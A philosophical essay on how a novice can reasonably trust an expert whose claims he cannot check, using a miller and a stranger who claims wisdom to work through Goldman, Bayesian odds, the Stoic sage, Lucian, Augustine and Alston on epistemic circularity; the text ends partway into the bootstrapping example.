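# Trusting an expert one cannot check: the circularity objection and the replies to it

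## Experts, sages and answers that cannot be checked

People take most of what they believe about medicine, law, engineering or the weather from others who know more. This works well enough as long as they can tell who knows more. When they can't, the knowledge they would need to judge an expert is the same knowledge they want from him. *Experts* (Goldman 2001), the starting point for most recent work on the subject, finds this problem in the *Charmides*, an early dialogue by Plato in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Cicero, Lucian and Augustine later took it up in a debate about the Stoic sage, the perfectly wise person who never assents to anything false or uncertain.

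Suppose a stranger comes to a small town and claims great wisdom. The townspeople ask him when the next eclipse will fall, whether the treaty their country has just signed will keep the peace for fifty years, and how one should live. He answers without hesitating that the eclipse will come on the ninth of next month, that the treaty will hold, and that a person should own little and want less. The town's miller has an offer for his mill that expires on Sunday, and he is half inclined to take it and live as the stranger recommends. How much of what the stranger says should he believe?

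### Experts and novices

An *expert* is someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject, and far more skill in it, than most people, whether or not anyone recognises him as an expert. This definition comes mostly from Goldman, and philosophers have disputed nearly every part of it.

Goldman starts with the idea that an expert holds more true beliefs on the subject, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* gives a counterexample to the part about false beliefs: a herbalist who suspends judgement on everything to do with conventional medical experiments. The oncologists testing a new cancer treatment may well have several false beliefs about it while she has none, yet nobody would consult her about it.

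Goldman also requires an expert to know a substantial body of truths, not just more than his neighbours, so someone who avoids a few errors common in his town is not yet an expert. Croce thinks this requirement is unnecessary if the point of experts is to help laypeople, since a young woman in a faith healer's sect who has read one introductory textbook of medicine can do the other members some good. That is true, but someone can help people without deserving their trust on hard questions. The stranger could be the best-informed person in town about treaties and still know next to nothing about them.

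Another proposed requirement for expertise is skill. In *Experts*, Grundmann describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician friend who answers any question he sends. Max acquires an enormous number of true mathematical beliefs, but he is not a mathematician because he can't work from the evidence himself. Fileva similarly says in *What Do Experts Know?* that a coffee connoisseur has to be able to judge a batch by tasting it.

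In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip distinguishes two senses of "expert". On the status conception, an expert is anyone whom the public treats as an authority. On the reliability conception, an expert is someone with a record of being right. Reliability deserves trust but is hard to see, while status is easy to see but charlatans can have it. The definition above follows the reliability conception, so the miller can know exactly what an expert is and still not know whether he has one in front of him.

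A *novice* is someone who lacks the knowledge to settle questions in a subject directly. Goldman assumes that the novice lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before he has to make up his mind, since otherwise he could just study the subject. A person is a novice or an expert only in a particular subject. The miller is a novice about eclipses and quite possibly an expert on millstones. Fileva warns against mistaking partial expertise for general expertise, using the 2020 lockdowns as her example. Epidemiologists know how a virus spreads, but whether to lock a country down also depends on economic and other harms and how to weigh them, and epidemiologists have no special authority on those questions. The stranger's three questions belong to astronomy, politics and ethics, and by claiming to be wise he claims expertise in all three.

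### Deferring, taking advice and being taught

To *defer* is to believe or do something because another person judges it right, not because one sees the reasons oneself. If the miller sells because the stranger says that one should own little, he is deferring. If the stranger instead gets him to notice that he has slept badly every harvest for twenty years over a business he no longer needs, and he sells because of that, the stranger has taught him something. The miller's reason then doesn't depend on the stranger's wisdom, since he would have the same reason if a child had pointed it out.

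Teaching is not always available. Goldman (2016), in *Expertise*, grants that doing something difficult and teaching it are arguably separate skills, and Grundmann holds that nobody comes to understand a thing merely by hearing from someone else why it is so. Often, a novice in a hurry can get only the expert's verdict.

Philosophers disagree about whether taking moral advice is a form of deference. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes someone who wonders whether eating meat is permissible, asks a friend, trusts her answer and acts on it. Hills asks whether this is acceptable, given that nobody objects to trusting the friend about whether animals can suffer. She treats taking moral advice as different from this kind of trust and less troubling. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, instead uses taking moral advice as an everyday example of deference.

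Both seem partly right, since advice usually mixes considerations with a verdict. The miller isn't deferring to the extent that he weighs what the stranger has pointed out and makes up his own mind, but he is deferring to the extent that the stranger's bare opinion influences his decision, even slightly. From here on, "taking advice" means weighing the considerations, and "deference" means relying on the adviser's say-so.

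### Checking the three answers

An answer is *unverifiable* for a person if they cannot check it with the resources they can spare when they must decide whether to trust it. The same answer may be verifiable for someone else, or for the same person later or with more resources.

Anybody in town can check the answer about the eclipse by looking up on the ninth of next month. But the miller's offer runs out on Sunday, so for his purposes the answer is unverifiable, although a neighbour who can wait a month could check it easily. An astronomer two valleys away could check it tonight with his tables, and the miller could send a rider to ask him if he can afford the fee. Checking can also require skill. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, remarks that checking up on his accountant might take some algebra, a common but not universal skill.

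The stranger's claim about the treaty is even harder to check. If the miller is sixty, he will not live to see the fiftieth year, though his granddaughter may. A war in the third year would refute the stranger early, but it would take fifty years of peace to support his prediction. Even then, the granddaughter would know only that there had been peace, not whether the treaty, exhaustion or a third country's navy had kept it. Historians will probably disagree about the cause.

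Waiting to see how things turn out doesn't obviously help with the question of how one should live. The miller can sell up and see whether he is content in ten years, but somebody who thinks that life is for duty or achievement will deny that contentment was the test. Nguyen calls a domain "subtle" when it has no test whose results a non-expert could read. He suggests, without trying to prove it, that morality is probably subtle, because good moral judgement leads to good recommendations but an immoral person wouldn't recognise them as good. Even if he is wrong, people don't agree on a test of how to live, so the miller would still have trouble checking the advice he was given.

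### Esoteric and exoteric statements

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* for a novice when the novice cannot tell from his own knowledge whether it is true, and *exoteric* when he can. He doesn't understand some esoteric statements because they use technical vocabulary. He understands others, like the stranger's date for the eclipse, but still can't assess them.

Goldman says it is a mistake to sort statements into these two classes permanently, because a statement is esoteric or exoteric only relative to somebody's position, and positions change. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in the year 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but ordinary people in Santa Fe on the day will be able to check by looking. Similarly, "If you do this to the engine, it will run again" is esoteric while the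 engine is dead, and exoteric once somebody has done it and the engine runs.

The passage from one class to the other matters because of a worry that Worsnip sets out. To find out whether someone has a good record, a novice needs a way to the truth that doesn't depend on that person's own testimony. But a novice who has such a way is in effect already an expert, and has little need of another. Goldman's point about time eases this problem considerably. The novice can get independent access to the truth after the expert has spoken, provided he remembers who said what. This is how correctly predicting the date of an eclipse could come to count as proof of skill. Grundmann accepts that this mechanism works but thinks it applies to few cases. He says that historians, mathematicians and philosophers don't make predictions of this sort, and that when scientists do, the results often come out in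 laboratories, in a form that laypeople can't read.

Nguyen objects to calling simple forecasts "esoteric". On his view, "It's going to rain tomorrow" is just not yet verifiable when the forecaster says it. The distinction matters little for the eclipse, since astronomers can work out the date now and the miller can't. It matters more for the treaty, because possibly nobody alive can know whether the peace will last. In that case, the stranger's answer is a guess that may come true, not expert knowledge that the public will catch up with in fifty years. "Unverifiable" is the safer word because it covers both cases.

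### Two rival experts

Goldman's own question has one more person in it. Suppose a second stranger arrives and says that the treaty will collapse within ten years. The miller can't believe both of them, so a general readiness to take people at their word is no use to him. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem: can a novice, while remaining a novice, have good reason to find one of two rival experts more credible than the other? (Grundmann sets beside it the plainer novice/expert problem, which is whether a single claimant is genuine at all.)

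Experts have a method here that novices lack. An astronomer can judge another astronomer by comparing his answers with her own. The miller has no answers of his own about treaties, or none that he trusts. He is more like a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but he may be able to find out whether each witness was really there, and how good her eyesight is. Goldman asks whether anything similar is possible with intellectual experts, and lists five places where a novice might look for evidence:

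- He can listen to the arguments that each expert gives for his own view and against his rival's.
- He can find out how many other experts agree with each of them.
- He can consult what third parties think of each one's expertise, including the opinion that degrees and other credentials express.
- He can ask whether either of them has an interest or a bias that bears on the question.
- He can look at how often each has been right in the past.

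The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman agrees that laypeople usually lack those reasons but denies that this makes their reliance blind. The miller may have none of the second stranger's reasons for thinking the treaty will fail, but still have his own reasons to think that the second stranger has good ones.

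### How evidence changes the odds

In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) note that Goldman gives no details on how to combine the five sources. Probability theory at least puts them on one scale, and Goldman uses the theory when he discusses experts who agree with each other.

Begin with the odds that the person is an expert before any particular evidence comes in. These are the *prior odds*. Then ask how probable the evidence would be if he were an expert, and how probable it would be if he were not. Dividing the one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, and the likelihood ratio multiplies the odds:

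odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

This is a convenient form of Bayes's theorem. Given the evidence, the probability that he is an expert is P(expert) × P(evidence | expert) ÷ P(evidence), and the probability that he is not is P(not expert) × P(evidence | not expert) ÷ P(evidence). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(evidence), which is often hard to estimate.

One of Nguyen's easy tests is whether a mechanic can get a dead car running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five mechanics in a city is competent, so the prior odds of competence are 1 to 4. A competent mechanic gets the car running nine times in ten, and an incompetent one three times in ten, because some faults are trivial. If the car runs, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4. The probability that the mechanic is competent rises from 20% to about 43%, so he is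 still more likely to be incompetent. A second success raises the odds to 9 to 4, or about 69%.

Multiplying by three again assumes that the second repair is independent evidence. If both cars had the same loose cable, an incompetent mechanic who could fix one could fix the other, and the second repair would hardly change the odds. The ratio for each new piece of evidence therefore has to be calculated with the earlier pieces taken as given. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it looks. A painted sign over the garage has a ratio of about 1, since competent and incompetent mechanics put up signs equally often.

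The prior matters as much as the likelihood ratio. If only one mechanic in a hundred had been competent, the same first repair would have moved the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. Nobody has measured what share of the strangers who arrive in towns claiming to be wise actually are, so the miller's prior is a guess, and it should probably be low. If he puts it at one in a hundred, he needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 just to reach even odds.

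## The Stoic sage and the argument that the unwise cannot find him

The stranger in the miller's town claims to be wise about eclipses, treaties and life. The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, held such claims to a strict standard. Their *sage* never assents to anything false or uncertain, and he lives by what he knows. In *Stoic Epistemology*, Hankinson describes sages as people who align their own will with the will of Zeus, which the Stoics identified with fate and the order of nature.

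The Stoics held that the sage never makes a mistake, but this didn't require him to know everything. They separated an impression, which is how things strike a person, from assent, which is the mind's acceptance that things are so. People don't choose their impressions, but Zeno held that assent is voluntary. Someone who withheld it in every doubtful case would never be in error, however little he knew. The Stoics' examples of questions nobody can decide included whether the number of stars is even. A sage would have no opinion on that, and he might well have none on whether a treaty will last fifty years.

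Zeno introduced the *cataleptic* impression, roughly one that grasps reality, to mark out the cases where assent is safe. It has to come from something that exists, represent that thing accurately, and reproduce the qualities peculiar to it. When the mad Orestes looks at his sister Electra and sees a Fury, his impression comes from something real but misrepresents it, so it isn't cataleptic. Arcesilaus, who became head of Plato's Academy in 272 BC and turned it towards scepticism, asked what would follow if a false impression could be exactly like a true one. Zeno saw that nobody could then rely on either, so he added a fourth condition, that the impression must be of a kind that could not come from something non-existent. Arcesilaus answered that no impression meets this condition.

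Accepting a cataleptic impression is not knowledge. Zeno showed the difference with his hand. An open palm stood for an impression, slightly curled fingers for assent, a clenched fist for apprehension (assent to a cataleptic impression), and the same fist held tightly in the other hand for knowledge. Only the sage has knowledge, but the Stoics thought that ordinary people could achieve apprehension. Their theory therefore allows the miller to grasp some truths. If "this man is wise" could be one of them, he could find a sage. But he would need an impression of the sage that no impostor could produce, in the spirit of Zeno's fourth condition.

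### Everyone else is a fool

The Stoics held that everyone is either wise or foolish. They believed in progress towards wisdom and, as Hankinson notes, considered it very important, but a person making progress was still a fool until he became wise. Plutarch, a critic of the school, reports that they compared this to drowning, since a man an arm's length below the surface drowns just as surely as one five hundred fathoms down.

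The Stoics themselves doubted whether anyone had ever become wise. Alexander of Aphrodisias reports that they allowed for one or two good men in history, rarer than the phoenix. According to Plutarch, Chrysippus, the school's third head and its main systematiser, claimed wisdom neither for himself nor for any of his teachers or acquaintances. Both writers were critics of the Stoics, but they had little reason to invent modesty for their opponents.

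In Stoic doctrine, the sage therefore served mainly as a standard, rather than as a living person whom people were told to find and obey. His way of assenting showed what knowledge is, and his way of acting showed what virtue is, so a person making progress had something to measure himself against. Hankinson leaves open whether the sage was ever more than an ideal, but points out that an ideal is only wishful thinking unless people can at least approach it. The Stoics did call the wise man the only true king, but that is a claim about who deserves authority and doesn't tell anyone where to find him. Stoic teachers still had pupils who trusted them, and the ancient critics attacked that trust.

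### Cicero and Lucian on choosing a school

The difficulty appears almost in passing in Cicero's *Academica* (45 BC; translated by H. Rackham, 1933). Cicero sided with the sceptical Academy, and near the start of the second book he explains, in his own voice, why he is freer than members of other schools. He says they committed themselves before they could judge which doctrine was best, because a friend guided them or they liked the first lecture they heard, and have clung to the doctrine they chose ever since, as if to a rock in a storm. They reply that they completely trust a teacher whom they have judged wise. Cicero would agree if novices could make that judgement, but deciding who is wise "seems to be a task that specially requires a wise man".

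Cicero adds that even if novices could judge, they would first have had to hear all the other schools. This second complaint is only about carelessness, and a conscientious student could meet it by attending more lectures. That wouldn't obviously help with the first complaint, that novices can't judge. But Cicero makes the first complaint only in a parenthesis, hedges it with "seems", and doesn't argue for it. He is criticizing anyone who commits to the fixed doctrines of a school, Stoic or not. The Academics, he says, argue on both sides of a question and act on what seems probable, so they don't need to have found a wise man.

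*Hermotimus*, a long comic dialogue by the second-century AD Greek satirist Lucian, deals with the same difficulty. Its title character, in the Fowler brothers' 1905 translation, is about sixty and has studied Stoicism for twenty years. He expects to need another twenty to reach wisdom and happiness, though he would be content with a single day of them. His friend Lycinus, who more or less speaks for Lucian, meets him hurrying to a lecture and tells him it is cancelled because the professor overindulged at a dinner the night before. Lycinus then asks how Hermotimus chose the Stoics in the first place. Hermotimus must answer as the layman he was then, without using anything the Stoics have taught him since.

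Hermotimus offers the school's size, its reputation and the dignified bearing of its members as reasons for choosing it, and Lycinus finds fault with each. He then considers examining every school before choosing one, but at twenty years each, ten schools would take two hundred years. The chooser would also need a trained critical judgement, and anyone who offered to train it would need somebody to vouch for him, who would need somebody in turn, and so on without end. Besides, all the schools may be wrong. If a man holds twenty beans and ten people guess the number, all ten may guess wrong.

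Lycinus finally grants, for the sake of argument, that Stoicism is true, and asks whether Hermotimus has ever met a Stoic who was completely free of anger, envy and pain. Hermotimus has not. Lycinus argues that it would not help if his teachers had come close, because a person on the doorstep is as much outside as one far away. Hermotimus, close to tears, resolves to get rid of his philosopher's beard and to avoid philosophers as he would mad dogs.

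Lycinus insists that he would have said the same to a follower of Plato or Aristotle. Sharpe (2024), in *Resolving Hermotimus' Paradox*, calls the difficulty a "startup problem" because only someone already wise could tell which school leads to wisdom, and such a person has no need to choose one. Sharpe doesn't think Lucian meant to discredit philosophy, and points to five places where Lycinus speaks of it without irony. In one, Lycinus recommends the skill of an assayer, who can tell sound coin from forged. On this reading Lucian attacks premature loyalty and defends critical inquiry, which fits the tone of those passages. But it doesn't help the novice much, because he lacks the assayer's skill too, and Lycinus himself goes on to ask how anyone would recognise a person able to teach it.

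### Sextus and Augustine

Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic, used the rarity of the sage against the Stoics. *Ancient Greek Skepticism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dates him to the second or third century AD. In *Against the Logicians* he argues from the Stoics' own principles. They hold that whatever a fool supposes is ignorance and that only the sage has a firm hold on the truth. Since nobody has yet discovered the sage, he concludes that nobody has yet discovered the truth either, and that the rest of us, being fools, grasp nothing. He adds that by this reasoning Zeno and Chrysippus count as fools.

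Sextus argues that the Stoics have no sage for a novice to recognise, which is a different objection from asking how a novice could recognise one. A Stoic could answer that ordinary people can have apprehension, which Zeno compared to a clenched fist, without being wise. On that view, they could grasp everyday truths like "it is day", but the miller would still have no one whose word he could take on how to live.

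The fullest version comes from Augustine, in *On the Profit of Believing*, written around 391 to his friend Honoratus. Augustine had earlier drawn Honoratus into the Manichees, a religious movement that promised to lead people to God by reason alone and mocked Catholics for demanding belief first. Augustine wants to show that believing first can be sensible, and his case is stronger if fools need a guide but cannot choose one by reasoning.

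Like the Stoics, Augustine holds that everyone is either wise or a fool, however clever or skilled. The wise know as much about man and God as a human being can, and they live accordingly. Only they have right reason, and only right reason leads to right action. A fool therefore does wrong in everything he does, except when he obeys a wise man, because he is then acting on the wise man's reason rather than his own. Augustine infers that fools would live better as slaves of the wise, even in farming, trade and marriage, and all the more in religion. He goes well beyond the Stoics, who used the sage as a standard, because he wants the fool to actually find a wise man and obey him.

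In the next chapter Augustine asks how the fool is supposed to do that. Hardly anyone dares to call himself wise openly, but most people do so indirectly, and they disagree about what wisdom consists in, so at most one of them can be wise. The fool can't identify a wise man by signs of wisdom, Augustine says, because nobody can recognise a thing by its signs without knowing the thing itself, and the fool doesn't know wisdom.

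### The argument in five premises

Put together, these passages suggest an argument that none of their authors states in full. It may be called *the circularity argument*:

1. A person should defer to someone only if he has good reason to think that person reliable.
2. Such a reason must come from the person's own word, from somebody else's word, or from one's own judgement of him.
3. His own word gives good reason only if one already has good reason to think him reliable.
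4. Somebody else's word raises the same question about that other person, and a chain of people vouching for one another gives no good reason if it never ends or if it loops back on itself.
5. One's own judgement of him gives good reason only if one already has the knowledge for lack of which one turned to him.

Therefore, a person who lacks wisdom can never have good reason to defer to someone who claims it.

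To see why the conclusion follows, suppose the miller lacks wisdom but has good reason to trust the stranger. The reason cannot be his own judgement, by premise 5. Nor can it be the stranger's word alone, by premise 3, because that word counts only once the miller has some other reason to trust him. That leaves a third person, say the schoolmaster, who vouches for the stranger. The miller then needs good reason to think the schoolmaster can tell who is wise. He can't judge this without wisdom, and the schoolmaster's own word is not enough, just as the stranger's was not, so somebody else must vouch for the schoolmaster. Either the chain continues for ever or it returns to somebody already in it, perhaps the stranger. By premise 4, neither gives the miller good reason to trust the stranger, which contradicts the supposition.

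Without the second half of premise 4, someone could accept everything else and still maintain that a large enough circle of people who vouch for each other supports them all. Philosophers call this kind of support *epistemic circularity*, which means backing up the reliability of a source with beliefs that come from that same source. The proof also applies premise 5 to the people who do the vouching, and so assumes that it takes wisdom to judge a judge of wisdom. This is plausible if, as the Stoics held, everyone is either a sage or a fool. But if wisdom came in degrees, the miller might be able to recognise someone slightly wiser than himself, who could recognise someone slightly wiser again.

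### How good is a "good reason"?

The argument is valid whatever "good reason" means, as long as it means the same thing throughout. But how believable the premises are depends heavily on which meaning is used.

If a good reason has to give certainty, premise 5 is easy to accept, because hardly anybody could be certain that a stranger is wise after watching him for a month. But then premise 1 is absurd, since it would forbid people to rely on their doctors. If a good reason only has to make the person's reliability probable enough to act on, premise 1 is sensible, but premise 5 becomes a bold claim. It implies that nothing a novice can observe for himself about a claimant will ever sufficiently raise the odds that the claimant is reliable.

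A single observation with a likelihood ratio well above 1 would probably refute the same argument about mechanics, because people have known many good and bad mechanics and can say roughly how often each kind gets a car running. But nobody can say how often sages behave in a given way. Even Hermotimus, after twenty years among the Stoics, had never met one, so he would have to guess the ratio's numerator, which is the probability that a sage would behave as observed.

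The rarity of sages makes them even harder to identify. Suppose that one claimant in a million is a sage, which is generous by Stoic standards. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 would raise a prior of one in a hundred to even odds, but it would raise this prior only to about one in ten thousand. The ancient argument therefore gets some of its force from the Stoics' extraordinary standard. A miller who only wants someone much better than himself at judging treaties starts with higher odds.

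### What it costs to reject a premise

Cicero and Lycinus accept something close to the conclusion. Cicero keeps weighing probabilities for himself, and Lycinus recommends living like an ordinary man. This is respectable, but it leaves people relying on their own judgement in the matters where, if Augustine is right, that judgement is worst. Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject a premise.

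Anyone who gives up premise 1 must hold that people may sometimes defer without any good reason. Small children do, and nobody blames them. But an adult who follows a charlatan can then offer the same defence as one who follows a sage. Permission to trust without reasons also doesn't help the miller choose between two strangers who contradict each other about the treaty.

Anyone who rejects premise 2 has to claim that there is another source of reasons. Lycinus jokes about one when he asks whether Apollo sent Hermotimus to the Stoics. Divine guidance would be such a source, and so would an inborn feeling for wisdom, but a person who relies on either has to explain why he trusts it. If he says that others told him it was reliable or that he judged it for himself, he is relying on the original three sources again.

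Premise 3 looks the hardest to deny. A real sage and a confident fraud can both say "I am wise", so saying it does little to tell them apart. Someone who thinks a bare claim is enough has to believe every claimant, including those who call each other frauds. The content of what the stranger says may impress the miller, but then the miller is relying on his own judgement.

Anyone who rejects premise 4 must say where the vouching can stop. He may hold that people deserve belief until there is reason to doubt them, or that the miller can judge the schoolmaster even if he can't judge the stranger. The miller may know from twenty years of dealing with the schoolmaster over flour that he is honest. But the miller also needs to know that the schoolmaster can tell a wise man from one who only seems wise, and their dealings don't show that.

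Most modern replies reject premise 5 and hold that people can judge an ability they don't have. Goldman's example of a juror who assesses eyewitnesses to a crime he didn't see already suggests this. Such a reply has to name something the novice can observe and explain how he knows that it goes with wisdom. Augustine thought this can't be done for wisdom, though it can for almost everything else.

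### Gold and wisdom

Augustine brings up gold and silver because they are the obvious counterexample to his claim about signs. People can recognise them on sight without owning any. If wisdom were like gold, the fool could recognise it in somebody else, and premise 5 would be false.

He answers that we perceive gold through the senses. It lies outside us, so we can see gold that belongs to other people. Wisdom is visible only to the understanding, and what the understanding sees is within the mind that sees it. With wisdom, "to have it is nothing else than to see". To recognise wisdom in another person, one must know what wisdom is, which requires seeing it with the mind and therefore having it. The fool doesn't have it, so he cannot recognise it in anyone.

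This is the best support for premise 5 in these texts, because Augustine gives a reason why wisdom should differ from other things that people recognise without possessing. It is also easy to find cases that fit. Someone who sees exactly why a proof works has, for that proof, the mathematician's understanding. If being wise is seeing rightly what matters in life, anyone who fully saw that another person had got it right would apparently be wise too.

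The claim about signs has a parallel in Lucian. Hermotimus tells how the sculptor Phidias worked out the size of a lion from its claw, and suggests that a few hours with each philosophy would be enough to judge the whole. Lycinus asks whether Phidias would have known the claw was a lion's if he had never seen a lion. Someone can recognize a thing from a sign only if he has already connected the two, and Hermotimus has never seen a whole philosophy to connect with its parts.

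One weak point in this argument is that "knowing what wisdom is" can mean two things. It can mean seeing as the wise person sees, which the fool by definition can't do, or it can mean knowing some facts about wisdom, for example that wise people seldom ruin themselves through greed. Someone who has never seen a lion can learn from hunters what its claws look like. Augustine's step from seeing wisdom to having it works only for the first kind of knowledge, while recognizing a wise person by signs seems to need only the second. Lycinus would ask how the fool learned these facts, and would suspect that he got them from someone he took to be wise.

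The other weak point is in Augustine's own definition of the wise man, who has knowledge and also "a life and manners suitable to that knowledge". A man's way of life is as visible as gold. A fool may not understand why it is wise, but he can see it without looking inside anyone's mind. Gold is also harder to recognise by sight than the comparison suggests. Plenty of people have mistaken pyrites for gold, and a careful buyer relies on a touchstone more than on his eyes.

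### Miracles and multitudes

Augustine has now told fools to obey the wise and denied that fools can find the wise with certainty. He says that only God can remedy so great a difficulty, and that nobody should even start looking for true religion without believing that God exists and helps human minds. Because fools use their eyes more readily than their minds, God gave them miracles to see. In Augustine's account, these miracles won Christ authority, his authority won belief, belief drew a multitude, and the multitude lasted long enough to strengthen the religion with age. A person who accepts this authority first reforms his habits, and so becomes fit to understand what he had accepted on trust.

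The miracles answer the point about gold, because people who couldn't perform a healing can still see one. But the fool sees a sick man getting up, and he still has to connect this with wisdom. By Augustine's own rule, he can't read the sign without knowing what it stands for. Augustine connects the two through belief in a God who cares about human affairs and would not leave people without some authority to rely on. In effect, he rejects premise 2 and adds God's help to the list of sources. Honoratus can accept this only if he already believes in such a God or is willing to start believing.

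Augustine also defines a miracle broadly, as anything difficult or unusual that exceeds the hopes or powers of those who wonder at it. By that definition, the stranger's eclipse is a miracle to everyone in town who can't calculate one. It would show that he knew some astronomy or had an almanac. Augustine prefers miracles that also help people, such as healings, which give them a reason to be grateful. But a competent doctor would earn the same gratitude from people who had never seen one, even if his views on God were worthless.

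In any case, Honoratus was born too late to see Christ's miracles. Augustine says that they no longer happen because they would not move people if they were common. He admits that he never saw Christ either, and that he believed a report because it was old and many people agreed on it. A reader in 391 therefore had only other people's word for the miracles, and premise 4 applies again to that testimony.

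The remaining reason for trust is the number of followers. Hermotimus gave this reason for choosing the Stoics, but by Augustine's reckoning nearly everyone in any crowd is a fool. Augustine replies that a foolish crowd can pass on the judgement of a wise minority. The schools of rhetoric are full of young men who will never be eloquent, yet they all study Cicero rather than some lesser orator because the learned few approved of him. This is a good account of how a crowd might come to be right, but eloquence is easier to recognise than wisdom. A speech can move people who couldn't have written it, so people can recognise eloquence without having it, as they can gold. Augustine has just denied that this is true of wisdom. Majorities also change. He counts more Christians in his day than Jews and idolaters together, but three centuries earlier the same test would have favoured the worship of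 Jupiter.

Augustine partly allows for this. He presents the Church's many followers as a reason to begin the search there, and says that if the truth is not there, one must look elsewhere at whatever risk. The circularity argument doesn't apply to that advice, since looking into a teaching first is not deferring to it. But by the end he wants Honoratus to entrust himself to Catholic teachers, which does mean deferring to them.

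His best defence is that he concludes only that no fool can find a wise man "by most sure knowledge". Elsewhere in the book he separates knowing from believing, and finds no fault in most beliefs that go beyond what a person knows, as long as the person realises that he doesn't know. So the fool may believe, without knowing, that he has found a trustworthy authority, and miracles and multitudes can count as evidence short of proof. This is consistent, but it weakens the support for premise 5. If signs can make it probable that the Church is a good guide, even though the fool doesn't know wisdom, they might do the same for a philosopher or the stranger. The gold argument would then rule out only certainty, which the miller could do without if the evidence were good enough.

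## The expert's own word and the word of others

The stranger claims to be wise, and the schoolmaster agrees. By premise 3 of the circularity argument, the stranger's word gives the miller no good reason to believe this until the miller has some other reason to trust him. By premise 4, the schoolmaster's word only raises the question of whether the miller has reason to trust the schoolmaster.

### What a claim to be wise is worth

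Suppose the miller initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the stranger is a sage and a 90% chance that he is a pretender. If sages and pretenders always claim to be wise, the likelihood ratio of the claim is 1, and the miller should stay at 10%. The claim may even count against the stranger, because a real sage might see little point in announcing his wisdom. Chrysippus never claimed to be wise. If sages claim to be wise 50% of the time and pretenders do so 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and the probability that the stranger is a sage drops to about 6%.

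With those numbers, a stranger's silence about his wisdom would be better evidence of it than a claim to be wise. Sages would be silent five times as often as pretenders, so his silence would raise the 10% to about 36%. This probably wouldn't last, since modesty is no harder than boasting and pretenders would soon learn to be modest. A person's claim about himself is good evidence only if it is harder to make falsely than truly. A town that whipped exposed pretenders might get more honest claims, but then the miller would be relying on the town's ability to expose them.

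Barnett (2013), in *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?*, gives an example of the same problem. Raymond visits an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a man whether he is a knight, the man says yes, and Raymond believes him. But a knave would also have said yes. If the three kinds are equally common, the answer raises the probability that the man is a knight from a third to 40%, raises the probability that he is a knave by the same amount, and lowers the probability that he is a fool to 20%. So Raymond learns that the man is probably not a fool, but he still can't tell whether the man is a knight, the best possible informant, or a knave, the worst.

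Goldman discusses Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who hold that an assertion gives its hearer some reason to believe it even if he knows nothing about the speaker. Burge says people are entitled to accept what others present to them as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. If they are right, premise 3 is false as it stands.

It doesn't help the stranger much, though, because such an entitlement is easy to lose. In one of Goldman's examples, someone sits in a parked car with his eyes shut while a man nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. He may well be right to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the man is wearing a blindfold. The miller already knows that most people who call themselves wise are not, and that is a stronger reason not to believe the stranger's claim.

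Goldman also suggests that ordinary trust may rest on more evidence than Burge and Foley suppose. A small child hears people talk about the cat or the toy under the piano, and can see that they are looking at it. She could learn from this that people mostly talk about things they are in a position to know. But nobody has seen a sage observe wisdom in this way, so this evidence doesn't support the stranger's claim to be wise. Premise 3 therefore needs a small correction. A person's own word can give good reason for belief when nothing counts against it, but something always counts against a claim to wisdom.

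### Why the senses may vouch for themselves

An obvious objection to being so strict about self-certification is that everyone's trust in their own eyes seems to rest on it. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The natural way is to collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many were true. Suppose you believe that there is a goldfinch outside the window. I can check by looking, but then I am using sense perception to test sense perception. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Even if ecologists could predict the goldfinch, their prediction would depend on observations.

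Alston distinguishes this from ordinary circular reasoning, in which the conclusion appears among the premises. The premises here are about goldfinches and trees, and do not include the claim that perception is reliable. The argument is still circular because anyone who accepts them is already treating perception as reliable in practice. Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He finds it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are basic too.

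Alston thinks that an argument for the reliability of perception can support its conclusion even if its premises rest on perception. Suppose that someone has good reason to believe there is a tree in front of him whenever it looks that way and nothing suggests otherwise. He then has good reason for each of his perceptual beliefs without first having any view about perception in general. If he finds that 97% of a large sample of these beliefs were true, he can infer that perception is reliable. Alston rejects the demand that he establish its reliability first, because whatever he used to establish it would need the same treatment, and so on without end. People have to stop asking for a further guarantee somewhere, so Alston thinks they may as well stop at the beginning.

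The argument can't persuade somebody who seriously doubts his senses, since he would reject the premises. Alston later admitted a worse limitation, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, it too can be certified by its own record. A person who wants to know which sources to trust, like the miller, therefore gets "a stone instead of bread". The miller wants to know whether the stranger is more like eyesight or more like a crystal ball, and both would pass this test.

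### The driver and her fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel invented a case in which self-certification looks plainly wrong. As Barnett retells it, Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable and no other way to find out how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "1/4", and she concludes that it was right again. After ten days, she credits the gauge with a perfect record and infers that it is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*.

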